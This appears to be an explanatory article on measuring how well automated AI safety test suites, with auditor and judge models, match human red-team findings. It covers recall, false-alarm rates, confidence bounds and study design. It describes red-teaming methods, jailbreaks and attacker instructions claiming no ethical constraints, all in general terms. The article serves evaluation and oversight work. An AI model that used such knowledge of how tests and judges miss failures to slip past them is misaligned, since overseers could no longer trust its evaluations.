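# Estimating recall, false-alarm rates and severity agreement of automated AI safety tests

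## What is counted when automated safety tests are checked against human findings

An automated safety test suite is a set of software-run tests that search an AI model for harmful or misaligned behaviour, such as helping with a crime, lying to a user or deleting files without being asked. The suite includes whatever decides whether a test found something bad, which today is often another AI model. Human experts look for the same kinds of behaviour by hand through red-teaming, which means attacking the model on purpose to expose its flaws. Developers use both methods, and they can check the suite by comparing its findings with those of the experts. The results of this comparison are expressed as a few simple fractions, which are easy to misread because the same test results can give 100% or 1% depending on what one counts.

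### What a suite does

Petri, an open-source suite launched in October 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, follows the usual steps of an automated safety test. Researchers write seed instructions in ordinary language, each describing a situation to explore. One seed might make the tested model an agent inside a fictional company and hide evidence of wrongdoing in the files it has to summarise. An auditor model plans from the seed, then talks to the tested model over many turns. It plays the users, invents tools and their results, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge model scores the finished transcript on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and people read the most worrying transcripts.

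Anthropic automates safety tests because there are far more behaviours worth testing than researchers can test by hand. Its pilot used 111 seeds on 14 models, which the company admitted was too few to explore many edge cases. In the larger, current tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions per tested model, from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. A judge model scored every session on several dozen dimensions.

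AI developers now rely on such suites to assess safety. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* notes that the safety results it lists come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red-teaming. Yet the reliability of the scoring is often taken on trust. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that over half of the evaluation tools among them used AI scorers. None of the tools explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI scores were.

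### What a human campaign produces

In a human campaign, the organiser gives experts access to the model, some instructions and a limited time to make it fail. The organiser must also choose a threat model, a description of the system, its possible weaknesses and the people and situations that might expose them. CSET compares this to testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about con artists gives them personnel files, and neither team is well equipped to find the weaknesses the other is looking for.

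At the public red-teaming event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, which CSET (2024) attended, the human findings were participants' reports of flaws in a single model. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document describing how the model was supposed to behave. Because a model's answers vary at random, participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce bad output, not just that it had done so once. A team of judges evaluated every report by hand over the weekend.

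Human testing produces a list of distinct, confirmed failures, which serves as the reference list when a developer checks an automated suite against it. The developer also needs a matching rule, written down in advance, for deciding when a suite finding and a human finding count as the same failure. Suppose an expert obtains dangerous dosing advice by posing as a nurse, and the suite obtains the same advice by posing as a vet. These are two failures under a strict rule and one under a loose rule, so the rule has to be set before anyone looks at the results.

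Human testers and automated suites rarely cover the same risks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. Instructions for people typically open with an objective and frequently list forbidden actions, while those for AI agents typically open with a role to play and often assert that no ethical constraints apply. The paper also reports 22,500 simulated attacks that varied only the instructions, not the attacking model or method. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. All the attackers were AI models, so the experiment is better evidence about suites than about people, but it supports the conclusion that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". If a suite misses something the experts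 found, the cause may be its instructions rather than its ability.

Practitioners are wary of automated testing tools. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated support but did not rely on the tools available. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites studies in which automation widened coverage but lacked the sense of context that people use to recognise real-world harm. A developer that wants to rely on an automated test suite between human campaigns needs more than these impressions. It needs to know what share of experts' findings the suite would also have found, and what share of the problems the suite flags are real.

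### The two-by-two table

A run is one recorded interaction with the tested model, which can be anything from a single answer to a long agent session. Each run either contains a real failure or is acceptable, and the test suite either flags it or passes it. The table shows the four possible combinations, with made-up counts for 1,000 runs.

| | Suite flags the run | Suite passes the run | Total |
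|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

All the basic rates come from these cells, and they differ mainly in what stands below the line.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of real failures that the suite finds | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Miss rate | one minus recall | 10 / 50 | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | share of acceptable runs that the suite wrongly flags | 95 / 950 | 10% |
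| Precision | share of flagged runs that are real failures | 40 / 135 | 30% |
| Prevalence | share of all runs that contain a failure | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |

A false-alarm rate of 10% and a precision of 30% describe the same 95 false alarms. Precision looks worse because acceptable runs are so common that even a small share of them can outnumber the real failures. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the suite flags a share *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of all runs, and precision is *rp* divided by that share. Precision therefore depends on prevalence, and a figure measured on one population of runs may not hold for another. If prevalence falls from 5% to 0.5% while recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, precision drops from 30% to about 4%.

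The formula for the flagged share also shows why a raw count of flags is a poor measure of safety. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply it to the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In their example, half the attacks on each of two systems truly succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet it counts 46% of attacks as successful on one system and 60% on the other. These figures imply a recall of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, so a comparison needs both rates, estimated separately for each system.

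The columns of the table also depend on a choice, because a judge model usually returns a score and somebody has to pick the score at which a run counts as flagged. Lowering that cut-off can raise recall and the false-alarm rate but cannot reduce either. A recall figure therefore means little unless it is reported with its cut-off and the false-alarm rate at that cut-off.

Classifying a test's findings as correct or false requires knowing which problems are real. In practice a group of experts decides this, and experts miss things. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an example from a neighbouring field, the automated auditing of tests for AI agents. One test's reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five AI models used as auditors noticed this, but the experts had missed it. Because the auditors were scored against the experts'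 revisions, such findings counted against them, so the paper calls its figure a "human alignment rate, not true precision". In safety suites too, a finding absent from the reference list should count as a false alarm only after experts have examined and rejected it.

### Failures, runs and prompts

Recall can be calculated over failures, runs or prompts. A failure here is an entry on the reference list; it is a distinct kind of unwanted behaviour and may appear in many runs. A prompt is the input that starts a run, and one prompt can start many runs with different results.

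If one failure appears in all 100 runs of a test (20 prompts with five runs each) and the suite flags only one of those runs, its recall depends on what is counted. Recall is 100% by distinct failures (one of one), 5% by prompts (one of 20) and 1% by runs (one of 100). All three figures are correct. The 100% matters to an engineer who needs one example to start on a fix, and the 1% matters to anyone planning to use the same judge to monitor live traffic. The 100% is also unreliable. If the suite has a 1% chance of flagging each such run, independently of the others, a repeat with another 100 runs would miss the failure entirely about 37% of the time.

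The summary "found once in 100 runs" fits both a judge that misses most failures and a model that rarely fails. If the tested model misbehaves in only one of the 100 runs and the suite flags that run, recall is 100% by runs as well, and the 1% is the prevalence of the failure. Only a check of the passed runs can distinguish the two cases.

Published work mixes these units. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported 89% success for one attack method and 31% for another. For the first method, a prompt counted as a success if the attack worked in at least one of 392 responses, while the second method got a single response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The team also took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a different study, left them unaltered and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama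 2 7B Chat, an open model, at a setting that makes answers very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The study that supplied the prompts had reported 31%, using a different judge and one try per prompt.

What counts as a "run" can also be unclear in modern test suites. In Anthropic's audit, the investigator can rewind and restart conversations, so one session may contain dozens of conversations that are separate from the tested model's point of view, but the judge scores the session as a whole.

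When the unit is the distinct failure, there is also no count of true negatives, because experts can list the failures a model has but not the ones it doesn't have. Recall and precision can still be calculated, since neither uses true negatives, but the false-alarm rate does and has to be calculated from runs instead.

### What a 95% confidence bound means

Any of these rates, computed from a sample, will be somewhat off by chance. To account for this, a developer might report a confidence bound, such as a miss rate of "at most 20%, with 95% confidence". The 95% describes the method used to compute the bound. If many developers drew samples properly and used this method, about 95 in 100 of their bounds would hold, but readers couldn't tell from the figures which ones. The 95% is not the probability that this developer's true miss rate is below 20%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence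 intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists the equivalent reading of intervals as a common error. The true rate is either below the reported bound or not, and assigning a probability to that also requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible each value was before the data came in.

A bound also does not rule out every value beyond it. It depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including random sampling and the honest reporting of results whichever way they came out, so Greenland and colleagues call intervals a "best-case measure of the uncertainty". The sampling assumption matters a great deal here because experts search where their threat model and hunches lead them, so the failures they find are not a random sample of all the failures a model has. The 95% confidence level accounts for chance in sampling but not for bias in how the experts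 searched.

Comparing two suites by eye is also risky. Their 95% intervals can overlap even when a direct test of the difference gives a P value of 0.03, meaning that a gap this large would be unusual if the two true values were equal.

### An invented example

An imaginary developer tests one model in two ways.

In Part A, experts run a red-teaming campaign, confirm 60 distinct failures and sort them by severity. The developer then runs its suite on the same model and applies a matching rule.

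| Severity | Failures experts confirm | Of these, failures the suite finds |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 6 | 4 |
| Serious | 18 | 15 |
| Minor | 36 | 32 |
| All | 60 | 51 |

The suite finds 81 real failures in all, the 51 in the table among them.

Part B counts runs. The suite carries out 10,000 runs, flags 200 and passes 9,800. Experts read all the flagged runs and confirm a failure in 100. They also read 490 randomly chosen passed runs and find a failure in 2.

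### What a comparison may answer

The narrowest question is how many of the listed human findings the automated test suite reproduces. For a single run, this is a count and needs no statistical inference. OpenAI does something similar when it re-tests GPT‑6 Astra against jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods.

If the developer wants to know whether the suite finds this kind of failure in general, the list is a sample of the failures that similar experts would find with similar instructions. The developer then needs both a confidence bound and an argument that the list represents that wider group.

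Most readers of a safety report want to know whether the suite finds all the failures that matter, including those that neither the experts nor the suite found. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red-teaming serves as an existence proof, showing that a failure exists without measuring how many others there are. Anthropic lists blind spots in its own audit, such as very long sessions, groups of models working together and languages other than English. It also says that no feasible number of investigations could characterise the rarest behaviours well.

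## How many human-found failures are needed to bound the miss rate

In the invented example, the suite finds 51 of the 60 failures that experts confirmed, so its recall is 85% and its miss rate is 15%. Other experts, or the same ones a month later, would have confirmed a somewhat different 60, and the suite's recall on those would have been a little higher or lower. The simplest way to estimate the possible error in the 15% is to treat the 60 failures as independent draws from all the failures that such experts would find. This assumption is optimistic, since experts don't search at random and one tester's findings tend to resemble each other, so it gives a best case from which the corrections start.

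### When the suite misses nothing

Suppose the list had contained only 29 human-found failures and the suite had found them all. If the suite missed 10% of such failures, it would find each one with probability 0.9 and all 29 with probability 0.9^29, or 4.7%. Any higher miss rate would make this result even less likely. Because 4.7% is below the 5% threshold, the developer can report with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%.

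The same reasoning works for a list of any length. A suite with miss rate *p* finds *n* failures out of *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the suite caught all 60 failures on the invented list, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 4.9%, so it could still miss nearly one failure in 20. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound for a suite that catches all *n* failures on a list is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is conservative, giving 30% for a list of 10 when the exact bound is 26%.

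The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, asked surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the exact bound to AI models. A model that gives no harmful answer to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, may still give one up to 0.57% of the time. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure as the numbers needed for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so a bound ten times tighter takes about ten times as many trials.

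Unlike the rule of three, the exact formula works at any confidence level, an advantage that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out for small medical trials. To bound the miss rate below 10%, a developer needs 22 clean results at 90% confidence and 44 at 99%. A two-sided 95% interval requires 36, more than a one-sided bound at the same confidence, because it reserves half of its 5% error for the lower limit.

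### When it misses some

Most suites miss something. With *k* misses in *n* failures, the upper bound is the miss rate at which *k* or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* failures from *n*. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians often call it "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it. Collins (2010) shows in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that the solution is a percentile of the beta distribution. The upper bound is the 95th percentile with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, which a spreadsheet can compute.

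The table gives the number of human-found failures a developer needs for each claim, with one-sided 95% confidence.

| Misses | Miss rate below 10% | Miss rate below 5% | Miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The confidence level is easy to confuse with the rate itself. The summary of Collins's report gives 29 trials with no failures, or 46 with one, as enough to show 95% reliability with 90% confidence. Those numbers are for 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence requires 45 trials with no failures, or 77 with one.

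In the invented example, nine misses in 60 give a one-sided upper bound of 24.7% on the miss rate, so the developer can claim a recall of at least 75%. The two-sided interval for recall runs from about 73% to 93%. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the lower bound in a rule for companies deciding whether to expand an AI system. A safety control is credited with either its planned recall or the one-sided lower bound from live tests, whichever is smaller. A control with a planned recall of 85% that caught 51 of 60 would be credited with 75%.

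### Which interval to use

Textbooks usually teach a simpler interval, based on the normal distribution. It is the observed rate *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). With no misses, *p̂* and the square root are both zero, so the interval contains only zero and wrongly implies that the miss rate is certainly zero.

The interval is also unreliable in less extreme cases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often a nominal 95% interval of this kind contains the true value. For a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at a sample size of 591, then falls to 79.2% at 592. This happens because counts are whole numbers. At 592, the interval for a sample with one observed event ends just below 0.5%, so all such samples stop counting towards coverage. Coverage drops again at some larger sample sizes. The common textbook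 advice to use the formula when *np* is at least 5 doesn't help much, because coverage can still be as low as 87.5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the same formula on simulated evaluations of language models, with 3 to 100 questions each and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

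Both papers prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Wilson's method, from 1927, asks which true rates are compatible with the observed rate, and for each candidate it uses the standard error which that candidate implies. With *z* = 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval, its limits are

(*k* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/(4*n*))

A Bayesian interval is the range that holds 95% of the probability after a prior distribution is updated with the data. Common choices of prior are the uniform prior, which gives all miss rates equal weight, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 100%. The methods compare as follows on the invented list and on a clean list of 29.

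| Method | Recall, 51 of 60 found (two-sided) | Upper bound on miss rate, 29 of 29 found (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 73% to 93% | 9.8% |
| Wilson | 74% to 92% | 8.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 74% to 92% | 9.5% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 74% to 92% | 6.4% |
| Normal approximation | 76% to 94% | 0% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters when the suite finds 51 of 60 failures, provided the developer avoids the normal approximation, but it matters a lot when the suite finds every failure. Under the Jeffreys prior, finding 18 out of 18 would be enough to report a miss rate below 10%, yet a suite that misses 10% of failures would get that result about 15% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when the event being counted has not yet occurred, and recommends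 a prior that openly uses existing knowledge. A developer could build one from the suite's earlier test rounds, though readers of a safety report would then have to trust the developer's judgement as well as its data.

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it is too wide. Its coverage is usually well above 95%, which is a real drawback when the aim is to describe a model's accuracy well. Brown and colleagues make an exception for users who insist that coverage never drop below the stated level. A developer claiming that its suite misses less than 10% of failures needs that guarantee, because understating the miss rate is the dangerous error. When there are zero events, Brown and colleagues' modified Jeffreys interval also uses the Clopper–Pearson upper limit. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a pass mark,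 and Wilson or a Bayesian interval is better for describing recall in a chart.

### Planning a test that a good suite can pass

To claim with 95% confidence that a suite's miss rate is below 10%, a developer needs a list of at least 29 human-found failures, and the suite must find all of them. A suite that misses 5% of failures, half the permitted rate, has a 0.95^29, or 23%, chance of doing so. In the other 77% of cases, the developer could not support the claim with this list even though it is true.

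The power of the test is the chance that a suite with a given miss rate passes. It rises slowly as the list of failures gets longer. A suite that misses 5% of failures passes 32% of the time when the test uses 46 failures and allows one miss, and 41% of the time when it uses 61 and allows two. To reach the conventional 80% power for this suite, the developer needs about 180 failures and can allow 11 misses. Better suites require fewer failures. A suite that misses only 2% passes the 61-failure test 88% of the time.

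A slightly longer list can make a suite much more likely to pass, because the number of allowed misses rises in whole steps. The hypothetical developer has 60 failures, one short of the 61 needed to allow a second miss. With only one miss allowed, a suite that misses 5% of failures would pass 19% of the time, less often than with the list of 29.

Approximate formulas are risky in planning for the same reason as in analysis. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* compares approximate and exact sample sizes for a tuberculosis test in cattle. Estimating a specificity (the share of healthy animals that test negative) of 99.85% to within half a percentage point requires 231 animals by the approximate method and 696 by the exact method. Estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within five percentage points requires 323 animals by the approximate method and 353 by the exact method.

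Comparing two suites takes even more failures. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model. The same formula gives about 340 failures per suite for distinguishing a 5% miss rate from a 10% one, if the suites run on separate lists. Running both on the same list usually takes fewer failures, because those that are hard for one suite to detect tend to be hard for the other.

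Kaur also gives a way to plan without a fixed 95% confidence level, by comparing how likely the result would be with a bad suite and with a good one. A suite that misses 10% of failures is about a fifth as likely to find 29 out of 29 as one that misses 5%, so that result cuts the odds that the suite is the bad one to about a fifth of what they were. The number of failures needed depends on the starting odds and on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose the developer starts at even odds and considers trusting a bad suite 100 times as bad as needlessly rejecting a good one. The result then has to be at most 1/100 as likely with the bad suite as with the good one, which requires the suite to find 86 out of 86.

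### Findings that resemble each other

These numbers hold only if each failure adds independent information. In a real campaign, a tester who discovers that fake legal documents work on the model will probably report several failures that use them. A suite will miss all of these failures if it never tries the technique, and will probably find them all if it does.

The usual correction for clustering is to divide the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of findings per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between the suite's results on two findings from the same cluster. Suppose the 60 failures came from 12 testers with five findings each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the effective sample size is 60/2.2, or about 27. As a rough guide, a Wilson interval for 85% recall on 27 failures runs from 67% to 94%, compared with 74% to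 92% for 60 independent ones. If 30 testers had contributed two findings each, the design effect would have been 1.3 and the effective sample size about 46, so the same number of findings gives a more precise estimate when more testers contribute.

Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which expects a whole number of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate vary from cluster to cluster. The two methods can give quite different answers when the suite catches every finding. Suppose the miss rate is 10%, each tester contributes a cluster of five findings, and the correlation within clusters is 0.3. Under the beta-binomial model, the suite has a 73% chance of catching all five of a tester's findings, compared with 59% under independence. With six testers and 30 findings, it would therefore catch everything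 15% of the time, while a developer who assumed independence would put the chance at about 4%. Bringing it below 5% takes ten testers and 50 findings. Multiplying the 29 findings needed under independence by the design effect would give 64.

The correlation is hard to estimate from a dozen testers. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that the standard adjustment, clustered standard errors, still gave intervals too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. A developer should at least report how many findings came from each tester and technique, so others can redo the calculation. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading AI companies, Kaur found none that reported the dependence between results.

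Adaptive testing makes the problem worse. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second independent trial requires a different operator who starts over without the first operator's notes.

### Stopping when the results look good

Checking the suite against human-found failures as they arrive over weeks, and stopping once the bound looks good, breaks the 95% guarantee. Suppose a developer will claim a miss rate "below 10%" if the suite has no misses after 29 failures, at most one after 46, or at most two after 61. Each check alone has an error rate just under 5%, but a suite that truly misses 10% of failures has a 9% chance of passing at least one of the three. Adding a fourth check, which allows at most three misses after 76 failures, raises that chance to 10%.

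Some stopping rules don't make the bound unreliable. If the developer tests until the first miss and calculates the bound from the cases before it, the bound still holds about 95% of the time. In a simulation by Decision Science News, a blog on the psychology and statistics of decisions, testers stopped halfway to the first defect. Almost all of their upper bounds were above the true rate, so the rule of three was overcautious there. The bound becomes unreliable when the developer decides to continue after bad results and stop after good ones.

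The simplest remedy is to fix the length of the list and the number of misses allowed before testing. A developer who wants to check the results several times can divide the 5% among the checks (a Bonferroni correction). With three checks, passing at the first takes 39 clean results instead of 29. With a check after each of 3,000 cases, it would take 105.

More recent methods give a bound that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops one for a related quantity, the chance that the next session reveals a kind of failure not yet seen. It simulates 1,000 evaluations, each drawing up to 3,000 sessions from 4,961 coding sessions whose failures are labelled. Because the true chance is known at each step, the paper can compare its bound with the true chance and with a Bonferroni-corrected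 alternative.

Repairing the suite between checks causes a similar problem. If the developer studies the nine missed failures, writes new tests for them and reruns the suite on the same 60, it may catch all 60. The 4.9% bound would not apply, because the new tests were written to catch those nine failures. The developer can only find out whether the repair helps the suite catch other failures by testing it on new ones.

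### Reruns, and the list as a sample

An automated suite seldom gives the same results twice, because both the tested model and the models that test it vary at random. If a suite finds a certain failure in 60% of its runs, three runs together find it 94% of the time. A developer can legitimately report the recall of one run or of three pooled runs, but it has to measure the procedure it will use in practice. Reporting only the best of five runs is misleading. If there are 60 failures and each run has an 85% chance of finding each one, the best run finds about 90% of them on average.

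Reruns can also make it unclear whether a rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

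How much reruns help depends on what the developer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. For a safety suite, the fixed set is the reference list, and the wider population is all the failures that similar experts might have found.

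The difference affects the error margins. Results vary between failures because some are easier to find, and within a failure because the suite finds it on some runs but not others. *B* is the variance between failures, and *W* is the average variance within them. With *n* failures and *r* runs on each, the standard error of recall (the typical size of its chance error) is √(*W*/(*nr*)) for the fixed list and √((*B* + *W*/*r*)/*n*) for the wider population. The table applies these formulas to 60 failures and 85% recall, assuming 60% of the variance is between failures.

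| Runs per failure | Standard error, fixed list | Standard error, wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.6 points |

With enough reruns, the developer can measure the suite's recall on these 60 failures almost exactly. Reruns barely reduce the uncertainty about recall on other failures, because that uncertainty comes mostly from having only 60 failures. Treating five runs on each of the 60 as 300 independent results would therefore produce an interval for it that is far too narrow.

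The distinction also affects comparisons between suites. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which announced the paper, notes that some pairs of AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Similarly, one suite can be clearly better than another on a particular list even when there is only weak evidence that it finds more failures in general.

Keller and colleagues tested their approach on 22 language models and three public benchmarks. They recommend generalised linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model. These gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions, only some of which can be checked against the data. NIST's announcement describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models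 were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. When the models judged whether arguments were valid, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. A test suite that consistently misses the same failures has specific blind spots, which new kinds of tests might fix, while a suite that catches a failure on some runs and misses it on others would benefit from more runs.

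## Human red-team findings as the reference list, and the failures nobody found

Recall measured on human-found failures probably overstates a suite's recall over all of a model's failures, because failures that are easy for people to find are usually easy for a suite too. These easy failures, such as those that come up on a common topic or after one simple trick, make up most of the reference list. In the invented example, the suite finds 51 of the 60 failures on the list, or 85%. It probably finds a smaller share of the failures the experts missed, which would put its overall recall below 85%.

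### How experts come to find what they find

The organiser's instructions exclude some failures before testing starts. At DEF CON 2024, a flaw had to violate the model card, so testers had little reason to report harmful behaviour that the card did not mention. CSET also observed that people at the conference almost always used "red-teaming" to mean attacking a model through prompts, and considered attacks on the surrounding software a different kind of test. A list from a prompt-only campaign will not include an attack that bypasses the model's safeguards through that software. A suite with the same scope will also miss the attack, but this won't lower its recall on the list. Automation doesn't solve this problem because, as CSET notes, somebody still has to decide which flaws to test for.

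The list also depends on the testers' skill and how much time they spend. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. The records covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. About 41% of the users never solved a challenge. Half made 18 attempts or fewer, while the most active user made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total.

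The challenges also differed in difficulty. About 28% of attempts succeeded on the easiest and 0.03% on the hardest. If attempts were independent and everyone had these success rates, 18 attempts would solve the easiest challenge 99.7% of the time and the hardest 0.5% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the hardest would be solved 26% of the time. Crucible's users knew that a solution existed, and they made 55,201 attempts at the hardest challenge. Testers in a red-teaming campaign don't know whether there is a rare failure to find, so they have less reason to persist, and a weekend event will mostly find failures that take a few tries.

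### Merging duplicates and matching findings

Testers often report the same problem in different words, so the organiser has to merge duplicates before counting failures. Merging can raise or lower recall even though the suite itself is no better or worse. Suppose 20 of the 51 failures that the suite finds are variants of one trick. Merging them leaves 41 failures, of which the suite finds 32, and recall drops from 85% to 78%. If instead the nine missed failures are variants of one problem, merging them leaves 52 failures, of which the suite finds 51, and recall rises to 98%.

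The developer therefore needs a written rule for merging as well as for matching. One practical test for merging two problems is whether the same fix would remove both. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* similarly suggests counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it.

The matching rule affects recall more directly. If a strict rule pairs 45 of the 60 human findings with something the suite found, recall is 75%, and if a loose rule pairs 55, it is 92%. *Security Benchmark*, from the data company Appen, compares two such rules for AI models that look for security flaws in web applications. One requires an exact match, and the other accepts a finding from the right family of flaws. The choice changes a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 12 percentage points. That is about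 as large as the sampling error on a list of 60. The gap may be wider for safety failures, because "sycophancy" has vaguer boundaries than "SQL injection", a standard way of attacking a database. A developer can report recall under both a strict and a loose rule to show how much it depends on the choice.

### When the suite grew out of earlier findings

Many test scenarios come from failures that human experts found. An engineer writes a test for each failure so that nobody overlooks it again. This is good engineering, but it makes recall on those failures almost meaningless, because the suite was written to catch them.

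Suppose 30 of the 60 failures come from a campaign that the engineers used when they wrote the suite, and the other 30 are new. If the suite finds all 30 old failures and 21 of the new ones, its recall is 85% on the whole list but 70% on the new failures. Only the 70% is evidence of how well the suite will detect other unfamiliar failures.

The same problem can arise less visibly. Engineers may have tuned the judge model's instructions on transcripts from an old campaign, or the experts may have read the suite's report before they started, which leads them to confirm its findings or avoid them. AI assistance also makes the two searches less independent, because testers who use the models that drive the suite are likely to find what the suite finds. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported on a security mailing list that several independent groups using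 language models were submitting the same vulnerabilities.

The remedy is a held-out campaign, in which the developer freezes the suite, then recruits testers who have not seen its scenarios or results and asks them to record any help from AI. After the testers and the suite have both finished searching, someone removes any sign of each finding's source and shuffles the descriptions. Two reviewers independently decide which descriptions refer to the same failure, and settle their disagreements before anyone reveals the sources. Without this blinding, a reviewer who knows that the suite needs one more match to pass may apply the matching rule too loosely. Once engineers use the results to repair the suite, the next measurement needs new testers.

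### Success rates and overlap

The Crucible records also allow a comparison of automated and manual attacks, but this comparison is not evidence about recall. Mulla and colleagues report a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones, counting each user's work on one challenge as one pair. The automated rate covers the 347 pairs in which the user automated at least some of the attempts. The success rate was 76.9% for the 160 fully automated pairs and 63.1% for the 187 that mixed scripts with manual work.

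The paper's abstract gives 5.2% as the share of users who employed automation, while its introduction gives it as the share of attacks. The figure best fits the share of user-challenge pairs. The 1,674 users tried an average of 3.96 challenges each, which makes about 6,630 pairs, and 347 is 5.2% of those.

Users chose their own method, so the 22-point gap may reflect differences between users as much as the effect of automation. People who can script an attack probably know more about the subject, and writing the script shows that they intend to persist. The labelling adds to the problem because the initial rules counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after five tries was recorded as a manual failure. AI judges then classified the less obvious sessions, but Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o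 identified 881. The paper acknowledges that it probably labels some manual sessions as automated.

A randomised experiment would remove the self-selection, but it would still be impossible to tell from two success rates how much the findings overlap. If scripts solved 21 of the 30 challenges and people solved 14, which is close to the reported rates, both could have solved as few as five of the same challenges or as many as 14. The scripts' recall on the human list could therefore be anything from 36% to 100%. The challenges were also set in advance, so the data contain no information about failures that nobody had thought of.

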